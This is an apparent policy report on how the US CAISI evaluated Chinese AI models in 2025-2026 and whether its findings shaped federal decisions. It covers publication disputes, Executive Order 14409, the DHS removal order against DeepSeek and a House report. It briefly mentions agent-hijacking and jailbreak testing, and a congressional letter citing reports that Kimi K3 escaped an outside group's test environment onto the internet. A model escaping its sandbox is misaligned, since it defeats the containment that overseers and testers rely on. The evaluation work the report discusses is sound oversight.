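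The members haven't settled how much a tester should publish either. In February 2026 they listed this as an open question, because details that let others check a hacking test can also help attackers or end up in a model's training data. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute later argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods while withholding dangerous material. Because staff and computing are limited, the French institute advised testers to establish first which decision a result will inform, who will make it, and what finding would change that person's mind.

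## The dispute over who evaluates and what is published, April to December 2026

Allied testers had not settled how much to publish. In Washington, that question became part of a dispute over who should test AI. Between April and November 2026, CAISI lost two directors, President Trump gave other agencies the lead in testing models for hacking ability, and officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. CAISI kept publishing about Chinese models. Its reports had stopped including results on Communist Party narratives before the reported instruction.

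### Two directors lost, and two plans for testing

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April. The White House removed him after four days, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The government had already designated the company a supply chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in early November.

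The turnover came as the White House was taking more interest in testing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April, was so good at finding software flaws that officials who had dismissed AI safety began to reconsider. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (4 May 2026) described a plan under discussion at the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the president's policy on computer security. Under the plan, the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use.

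A day later, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. Two parts of the government were now preparing to do similar work. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section about the agreements from its website without explanation.

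### The order of 2 June

Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He put three officials in charge of testing: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of defense (through the director of the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). They had 60 days to complete two tasks.

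The first was to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced hacking capabilities, with a threshold, set by the director of the NSA, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which American developers can ask the government whether a model they are building passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get it early. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to those partners, though news reports often described them as coming before the model's wider release. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any compulsory licence.

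The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials the three leaders must consult. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and Commerce isn't among the departments that the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

Before the order, CAISI led this kind of cooperation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group through which CAISI's staff worked on tests with the NSA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. TRAINS was still growing in May 2026. The order therefore changed who was in charge more than who took part. Some officials complained that Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, according to The Wall Street Journal.

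Some also doubted whether the new leaders could do the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order provided no new money and didn't define a covered frontier model. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported, so outsiders couldn't see how it had resolved these questions.

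The order matters less for assessing Chinese AI than it first appears to. Its classified benchmarks can cover any model, so the NSA could run them on Chinese open-weight models, but they measure only hacking. Trump did not assign anyone to measure how far China lags overall, how its models handle political topics, or what information they can provide about biological weapons. He also did not prohibit CAISI from publishing.

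### What stopped and what continued

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had separately directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and identifies national cyber director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction is known from press reports, so its exact wording and scope are uncertain.

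CAISI was publishing little about American models to begin with. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May but had published only a handful of reports, most of them about Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's work includes a joint pre-release test with Britain from when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, but no later report devoted to an American model. CAISI's findings weren't reaching the public through the companies either. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI.

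NIST continued to publish reports on Chinese models after the Journal's story. It released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later, both within seven weeks of the story. Each included scores for leading American models for comparison, so some figures on American capabilities were still being published. The instruction may have covered only models that companies had submitted for testing, or officials may have made an exception for Chinese ones.

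| Chinese model | Published | Main subjects | Communist Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, downloads | Tested in two languages |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Ability, downloads | Tested in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Ability, lag in months, cost | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Ability, hacking, safeguards, hijacking | Not covered |
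| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | 23 July 2026 | Hacking | Not covered |

The reports on V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not cover political narratives, which were a prominent part of the DeepSeek evaluation. The V4 report came out on 1 May, more than a month before the Journal's story, so the June instruction can't explain the first omission. Cost is also an unlikely reason, because CAISI already had questions in four languages and could run V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own computers. CAISI may have stopped running the test, or it may have run it and not published the results.

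The omission is odd because political narratives are the one subject the AI Action Plan explicitly tells CAISI to publish on, though only "as appropriate".

CAISI has also published new material since August. Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, and by early December NIST's list included an item about it, above the Kimi K3 assessment. The list also includes guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring *uplift*, the extra ability people gain from using a model. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

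These items are hard to reconcile with the Associated Press report of 8 November, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which said CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Either the GLM-5.3 item was already online by then and the description was too broad, or CAISI resumed publishing afterwards. In both cases, the only work clearly missing is separate reports on American models and results on Chinese propaganda and censorship.

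### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June. His office released the letter four days later with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He did not oppose the NSA's new role. He called the agency's expertise critical and wanted it to work with CAISI.

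Budd's main argument was commercial. He wrote in his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models, and that open results help other researchers build better tests. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. The more natural reading is that the director decides only the threshold and that the order leaves open who decides about sharing, but an agency could read it as Budd did.

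Budd got much of what he had asked for on Chinese models within a month of his letter, when CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. No public evidence connects the reports to the letter.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was more hostile. His letter of 13 August to commerce secretary Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), put four questions:

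- Why had the White House ousted Burns and Fall, why had CAISI removed documents about its testing agreements, and why had officials blocked its reports?
- What would the department do about Kimi K3's weak safeguards, and about reports that the model had escaped from an outside group's test environment onto the internet?
- How would it measure and reduce the risks from Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
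- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The letter's second paragraph says Fall "resigned", but its first question says Fall was "ousted". The Associated Press also reported a resignation. Khanna had a better case on the fourth question, where he quoted the administration's own Action Plan.

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, though neither letter required a reply. A single member of Congress can ask a department for documents, but forcing it to provide them generally takes a committee subpoena, and Khanna's party was in the minority in 2026. In November the Associated Press still treated the halt as unexplained, and the White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

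### A new name and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last revised on 30 September 2026, uses the new term. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) around the same time. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in almost every field, but NIST's new guidance uses the term for ordinary AI as well, so foreign readers may misunderstand the guidance.

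After the change of name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same duties that Lutnick gave the centre in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They include looking for malign foreign influence, so under its stated duties the centre should be testing for propaganda.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vice President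 JD Vance, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

None of the published tasks is about assessing foreign AI. Two weeks after the announcement, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, which mostly concerns American companies. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had formally established the force and had commissioned a report on AI's risks, though from his science advisory council rather than the force.

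Clayton's presence may still give the force an informal role, because he can raise the agencies' secret judgements on China in a discussion of American regulation without needing permission. CAISI's findings are not guaranteed to reach that discussion, because none of the members named in these reports runs CAISI or NIST.

### The case for secrecy

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the maker privately and publish after it has issued a repair. This doesn't work for an open-weight model because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. If CAISI reports publicly that such a model from China is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, criminals learn which free model to use, and defenders learn about a danger they can only partly remove.

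Publication can also spoil the tests by letting developers train on them. CAISI can keep the tasks private, as it does with PortBench, but a rival can still learn from a general description which abilities the US government is monitoring. The harm is smaller for tests of safeguards. If Z.ai trains its next model to resist the jailbreaks in CAISI's report, the score will be less informative, but the model will probably be somewhat safer.

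Intelligence agencies can run tests that CAISI can't. If the NSA learned that a foreign military unit was studying the control software in American water systems, it could build a copy of that software and measure whether a Chinese model helps someone attack it. The result would be far more useful to a president than a score on a public set of browser flaws. Publishing the result would reveal the weakness in the water systems and how much the NSA knew about the unit. Classified and unclassified results are most useful together, which is a serious argument for giving officials who are cleared to see everything responsibility for both.

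CAISI also depends on trust for access to American models, because it can't compel companies to submit them. A company that expects a damaging public report before a launch may decline. In the order, Trump offered developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property in exchange for early access. CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models depend partly on that access.

These arguments are strong for exact methods, working attacks and unreleased models. They are much weaker for summary results on a Chinese model whose weights are public, because Moonshot and Z.ai already know what their models can do and anyone else can find out. The abilities of GLM-5.3 wouldn't have stayed secret if the US government had said nothing. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which found that the model had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop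 attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. An unclassified result on public software does not create this risk.

### The case for publication

Outsiders have found weaknesses in CAISI's work that its staff had not mentioned. For example, independent analysts could question the low software-repair score CAISI gave DeepSeek V3.1 only because CAISI had published the score for each benchmark. In a classified report, the same score might have gone to the White House with nobody able to question it. The NSA has skilled reviewers, but they don't include the model's developer or the thousands of engineers who use it.

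Most of the people who need the results have no security clearance. A bank choosing a model for customer service, a hospital's network manager and most congressional staff can't read a classified benchmark. Such people make many of the decisions about Chinese AI, because American companies adopt the models one at a time without asking the government. The clearinghouse that Trump created in the June order can warn them about flaws in their own software, but it won't warn them if an agent built on a particular Chinese model obeys instructions hidden in an email.

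Publishing a report also protects the findings from political editing. Because CAISI published its scores, readers could check Lutnick's 2025 slogan, "American AI dominates", against them. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened at CAISI, but it would be very hard to detect if the findings were unpublished.

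Selective publication can mislead even if every report is accurate. If an American and a Chinese model are equally good and CAISI runs ten tests with some random error, each model will come out ahead on about five. If officials release only the tests that the American model won, readers will see it win every time. Choosing benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did for V4, doesn't stop anyone from withholding a whole report. Foreign governments have extra reason to worry about selection because nearly all of CAISI's reports are about Chinese models.

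Much of the conflict goes away if CAISI publishes scores, outlines of its methods and margins of error, but withholds the tasks and working attacks. The Kimi K3 assessment roughly followed this approach, reporting the number of browser flaws for which the model reached each milestone but not the code. A fixed delay could protect defenders who need time to prepare. It is harder to decide who may withhold a result and for how long. An official who also has to defend the administration's record on China will be strongly tempted to hold back unwelcome results.

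### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the report didn't name. The sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account establishes that people close to CAISI were worried about the arrangement, but not what the White House office has asked for or whether it has changed any result.

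Supporters of the arrangement think it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June are the best evidence for their view, because they suggest that even excellent tests have little effect if they don't reach the people making the decisions. When the administration used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the models' abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier. According to Transformer, these tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among advisers and business leaders with access to the president.

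UK AISI shows that a laboratory can be close to those in power and still publish. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ. In July, it published its own estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. Its place in government is public and formal, so outsiders know whom its leaders answer to.

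An informal arrangement lacks that advantage. Lutnick would remain responsible for CAISI's reports, but someone else might influence which tests it ran or which results it released, and an outsider would struggle to tell who had decided. A strong director could refuse an improper request or put it in writing. Raman has to do this while running all of NIST, and knows that the White House removed a previous director within days.

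CAISI also has little money to help it assert its independence. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. On that count, the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

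Exact staff numbers are harder to find, but Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people as CAISI. It also credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A few dozen urgent requests a year from the White House could take up much of such a small team's time. CAISI would probably first drop tests the White House hadn't requested, such as whether a new Chinese model repeats Party claims in Arabic or Spanish.

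## What decision makers did with the findings

CAISI now publishes on Chinese models much faster than it used to, but few American decisions can be traced to what it published. The most forceful decision so far, an order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies, came almost ten months after CAISI's evaluation of the company. The sources that homeland security officials are known to have cited don't include CAISI. The table shows how long the public waited for an American assessment of each model.

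| Model | Released | US assessment published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

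CAISI's evaluation of R1 came out 253 days after the model's release, and 184 of those days passed before the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. According to the insider account in Just Security, CAISI had tested R1 within a week, so testing explains little of the delay. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after that model's release, but came out on 17 July.

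UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in only seven days because they ran just two tests, both of hacking. Their assessment also seems to be the only one in the table published before the model's weights. Network defenders had four days to read it before criminals could run their own copies of the model.

These figures measure how fast CAISI responds to releases that developers announce themselves, so they don't show that anyone in Washington can detect a strong Chinese model before it appears. The table also leaves out models that CAISI hasn't written about. American security agencies accused six companies of distillation in September 2026. CAISI has published assessments of models from three of them (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai), but apparently none from the other three (Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun). The count also stops at publication, when an official who might use the finding has only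 just received it or has already made a decision.

### DeepSeek: limits before and after the evaluation

American states restricted DeepSeek long before CAISI published anything about it. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had done so by 18 February 2025, four weeks after R1's release. One executive order barred state employees and contractors from using DeepSeek on state devices, and barred everyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills that would keep other Chinese models off state devices too. None of these states had a published federal evaluation to rely on, but they hardly needed one to decide that employees shouldn't enter official information into an app that stores its data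 in China.

In Congress, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act was also pending before the evaluation. On the day CAISI published its findings, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped they would bring the bill more support from both parties. His remark is unusually direct evidence that a politician wanted to use a CAISI finding, though for a bill he already supported.

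S. 765, a Senate bill with the same aim, would have been a poor match for the findings. According to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write standards for removing these from agencies. That definition would arguably exclude an American contractor's product built on downloaded DeepSeek weights. Yet CAISI's most worrying results, on hijacking and jailbreaking, came from the weights and would apply to that product as much as to the app.

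Congress passed a law in December 2025 aimed at DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) mentions the law, citing TechCrunch, but doesn't connect it to CAISI. The law came about ten weeks after CAISI's evaluation. The evaluation could have influenced it, but bills of this kind usually take longer than that to write and pass, so the members behind it had probably made up their minds earlier.

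#### The removal order of July 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further on 24 July 2026, when its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products at once or request an exception. The order includes products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's technology. CISA decides whether to grant exceptions, and agencies must show a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential mission.

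Mullin used a power that Congress created in 2018 and no agency exercised until September 2025. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that anyone, inside or outside the government, can refer a supplier to the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The council reviews public and non-public information and sends a recommendation to DHS for civilian agencies, to the Pentagon for defence agencies and to ODNI for the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department, including NIST, has a seat on the council by law, so CAISI's results had an official route to the council.

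DHS acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", which isn't part of the published order, so it's unclear whether that evidence included CAISI's findings. Bot Mutiny reports that DHS's footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app by NowSecure, a mobile security company. CAISI's absence from that list suggests its findings weren't included, but the list may be incomplete.

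The reasons DHS gave also look more like the concerns of early 2025 than like CAISI's findings. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems, that the hosted service collects personal information, and that the iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities. These reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and service, so they don't explain why an agency should remove an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The only reason DHS gave that could apply to such a product was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI had measured one such vulnerability, how readily agents obey an attacker. That finding would have been a much better reason than the possibility of malware, for which CAISI's evaluation gave no evidence.

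DHS singled out DeepSeek, although Moonshot and Z.ai are subject to the same Chinese laws. This may be because investigators had spent 18 months building a case against DeepSeek and had nothing comparable on the others. CAISI's reports could also support the choice, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted the public hijacking attacks much better than DeepSeek's earlier models had in a different test, but DHS doesn't appear to have made that argument.

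Much of that case came from Congress. The House report in DHS's footnotes is presumably the select committee's "DeepSeek Unmasked" of April 2025, which relied on OpenAI, private testers and a chip research firm. If so, evidence from private companies reached DHS through the committee, while the government's own laboratory had no visible influence on the decision. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, welcomed the order in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), crediting the committee's investigation without mentioning CAISI.

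DHS made the order public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, and it appeared in the Federal Register the next day. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance on 24 July to request an exception. That period ended on 22 September, before most contractors could have known that the order existed. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far.

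Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems, had still not passed in October.

### Three evaluations with no visible decision

No federal decision has been publicly tied to CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. The eight-month lag that CAISI calculated for V4 may have helped reassure policymakers, but policymakers who are reassured seldom make a decision that outsiders can date.

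CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was clearly relevant to the Commerce Department, which had already put the model's developer, Z.ai, on the Entity List. But that list restricts exports to Z.ai, not downloads of its models, so export officials could do little with the finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. The finding did give American software companies a reason to try the model. CAISI published the assessment one day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which immediately became the focus of debate in Washington.

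### Kimi K3: ten days in July

A year earlier, in the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules inside the administration to restrict Chinese open-weight models, based on its powers to protect American supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the drafts. This account comes from *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays an Axios story with one source, so the details could be wrong.

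Commerce may have been drafting rules on Chinese models during the same months when, according to the insider account, it was holding back CAISI's results on R1. The leaders who reportedly couldn't decide what to do with the results may have been waiting to see what happened to the draft rules. Nobody has shown that the people who wrote the rules had read the results.

By July 2026 some of the officials who had resisted regulation had left, and those who wanted restrictions were becoming more vocal. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. By 19 July the model had attracted so many users that the company ran short of computing capacity and suspended new consumer subscriptions. News of a push to ban Chinese models broke on 20 July. The next day, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration would look into whether Chinese models had been distilled from American ones,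 and could impose sanctions if they were "stealing from US companies".

UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 findings on Thursday the 23rd, after both the push for a ban and the threat of sanctions. The next day, Mullin ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, though the public didn't learn of the order until October. By Saturday, Lutnick was citing the Kimi K3 result as proof of the American lead, and Sacks was citing it to argue against the panic. The administration could consistently reassure the public about one Chinese developer while removing another's products, because a weak model can still be a security risk, but few people outside government could have known that it was doing both.

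The assessment also had little bearing on the decisions under discussion. A ban on American companies' use of Kimi K3 should depend mostly on whether the model is safe to use, such as how easily an attacker can hijack an agent built on it, but UK AISI and CAISI had tested how well the model attacks other people's computers. Bessent's sanctions depended on how Moonshot had trained the model. The results were directly relevant to whether the United States was still ahead in hacking ability, and Lutnick used them to address that question.

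No ban on Kimi K3 or sanctions on Moonshot appear to have followed the assessment. But it hadn't settled the matter for everyone in the president's party. Senator Tom Cotton wrote a letter on 29 July about companies' reliance on Chinese models, and in November two Republican chairmen in the House were still recommending restrictions.

The assessment probably made an existing position against a ban easier to defend, rather than stopping the ban itself. It gave opponents a good argument at the right moment, and officials may well have repeated it in meetings. But opponents had also won in 2025, when there was no published assessment of any Chinese model, and Sacks had favoured light regulation long before Kimi K3. Meeting records or drafts of a proposed ban could show otherwise, but neither is public.

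### After the distillation advisory

The advisory of 8 September came seven weeks after Bessent threatened sanctions if foreign models were found to be stealing from American companies. The advisory contained such a finding, but by early December the Treasury seemed to have announced no sanctions over it.

The advisory has had no visible effect on the Entity List either. Z.ai was already on the list, and Commerce doesn't appear to have added any of the other five companies because of distillation. Adding a company would limit its access to American chips, but it wouldn't close the fake accounts or resellers that the agencies said the companies were using to reach American models.

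Bot Mutiny points out that DHS didn't cite the advisory in its DeepSeek order. It couldn't have, because Mullin issued the order more than six weeks before the agencies published the advisory. Readers who learned of both in the autumn could mistake the order for a response. DHS might have seen the underlying evidence earlier, especially since CISA is part of the department, but its published reasons for the order were about data and software flaws.

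Diplomacy had also begun before the advisory, with Chinese officials defending distillation in talks in July. Global Times, citing Reuters, reported that the two governments planned further talks on AI in September. The advisory may have been useful to American negotiators as an agreed list of complaints. Neither government has announced an agreement on distillation.

American AI companies were the advisory's main readers, and they could act on it without waiting for the Treasury. A company that closes suspicious accounts has little reason to announce it, since the announcement would show the account holders how the company caught them. The advisory's most useful effects could therefore be hard for outsiders to see.

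### The House report of November 2026

The advisory's clearest documented use was in Congress. On 20 November 2026 two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar, published a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy. Congress normally reads government assessments rather than producing them. The report combined the agencies' findings with evidence that neither CAISI nor the intelligence agencies had published.

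#### How the chairmen worked

The two committees began their inquiry in April 2026 by sending letters to companies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). CAISI's evaluation of V4 came later, so it can't have prompted the inquiry. The committees concentrated on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Staff requested documents and briefings, and read the companies' written answers and internal evaluation records. They also held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, and received classified briefings.

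The internal records are the most valuable part of this method. CAISI can count downloads, but the committees could ask companies what they did with the models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the three companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These companies were chosen because they use Chinese models, so they can't show how common the practice is. The finding that such use is widespread across the economy has to rest on other evidence, and the chairmen found the use hard to track.

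#### What they found

The chairmen concluded that companies choose Chinese open-weight models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Drawing on the September advisory, they also found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They added that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If those firms are selling the data willingly, sanctions on the Chinese buyers would address only part of the problem.

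In their account of Chinese strategy, they warn that access to Chinese models may become more restricted. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. A company that depends on such a model would then have to pay more or change supplier.

The chairmen cited NIST's finding, from CAISI's work on hacking, that the newest model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) was the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date. They also cited an American developer's September report that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Based on both, they argued that officials could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

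The dates modestly support them. The model was presumably GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, a little over four months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April. UK AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking, so this gap is at the short end of that range. UK AISI had left open whether open-weight developers could match the sudden improvement of the April models. If the American developer's comparison is right, one of them did so in August. The American developer competes with Z.ai and may gain from alarm about it, but the comparison fits NIST's finding.

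The chairmen also gave an example of real harm. Over several days in late September and early October, attackers broke into some of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A real attack is better evidence of danger than a simulation with no defenders, but an account of what the model contributed would make the evidence stronger, since a skilled attacker might have got in without it.

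Two public annexes cover Zhipu's links with the Chinese army's cyber force and state support for Chinese AI developers. A third annex is classified, so readers outside government can't tell whether it contains intelligence estimates of unreleased Chinese models, evidence on the hacking of American companies, or only the sources for statements in the public text. Readers can assess the chairmen's conclusions on distillation and hacking without it, because the advisory and NIST's finding are public. The chairmen's claims about Beijing's intentions are harder to assess, because readers don't know how much of the supporting evidence is secret.

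#### What they recommended

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for where companies obtain models, and an AI "bill of materials" listing the models and components inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend sharing more information about threats, punishing illicit extraction and working with allies.

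A developer can download a Chinese model, alter it and sell it inside a product under another name. This makes a ban on Chinese models hard to enforce, because buyers may not know a product contains one. The committees ran into this problem, and the bill of materials would address it. DHS has the same problem, since its order already covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek.

Another recommendation is that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically, a duty CAISI has had since June 2025. The recommendation suggests that the chairmen, who had read and used CAISI's work, didn't think the existing effort was enough.

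Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money upfront. If Montgomery is right, publishing better test results won't change much by itself, and the recommendations to subsidise an alternative and restrict some uses matter more than the one on evaluation. But companies might respond to a hijacking rate that threatened their own customers. CAISI has published too few hijacking rates for anyone to know whether they would.

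Some legislation was already under way. In early September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. That was 11 weeks before the chairmen reported and two days before the distillation advisory, so neither document can have prompted the bill, though both could still help it win votes.

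### Which findings shaped a decision

The table sorts the American cases by what the public evidence supports.

| Finding | Decision it could have affected | Evidence of a link | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's unpublished R1 tests, early 2025 | Commerce's draft rules, blocked in summer 2025 | None public | The record cannot tell |
| House report on DeepSeek, April 2025 | DHS removal order, July 2026 | DHS apparently cited it | Preceded the decision and probably helped shape it |
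| CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025 | Bills to ban DeepSeek from federal devices | LaHood's statement | Justified a position already taken |
| The same evaluation | December 2025 law and DHS removal order | Timing only | The record cannot tell |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 and GLM-5.2 evaluations | None identified | None public | No known decision followed |
| Kimi K3 assessment, July 2026 | Proposed ban on Chinese models | Statements by Lutnick and Sacks | Justified a position already taken |
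| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | Sanctions and export listings | The House chairmen used it | No known decision by early December |
| House report, November 2026 | New limits on Chinese models | Too recent | No decision yet |

The table omits the state limits of early 2025 because no federal finding preceded them. It also omits the best-documented case of a finding that changed behaviour, because that case is South Korean. South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to stop passing on users' questions. The regulator dealt directly with the company, so it didn't have to persuade another department.

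Two of the judgements could easily change. "No known decision" covers both officials who never considered a finding and officials who considered it carefully and chose to do nothing, and only internal papers can show which happened. For DeepSeek, the relevant papers are the Federal Acquisition Security Council's recommendation and the evidence attached to it. If they include CAISI's hijacking results, CAISI's first evaluation helped bring about the broadest federal restriction on a Chinese AI developer so far.

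## Why findings stall, and the remedies proposed

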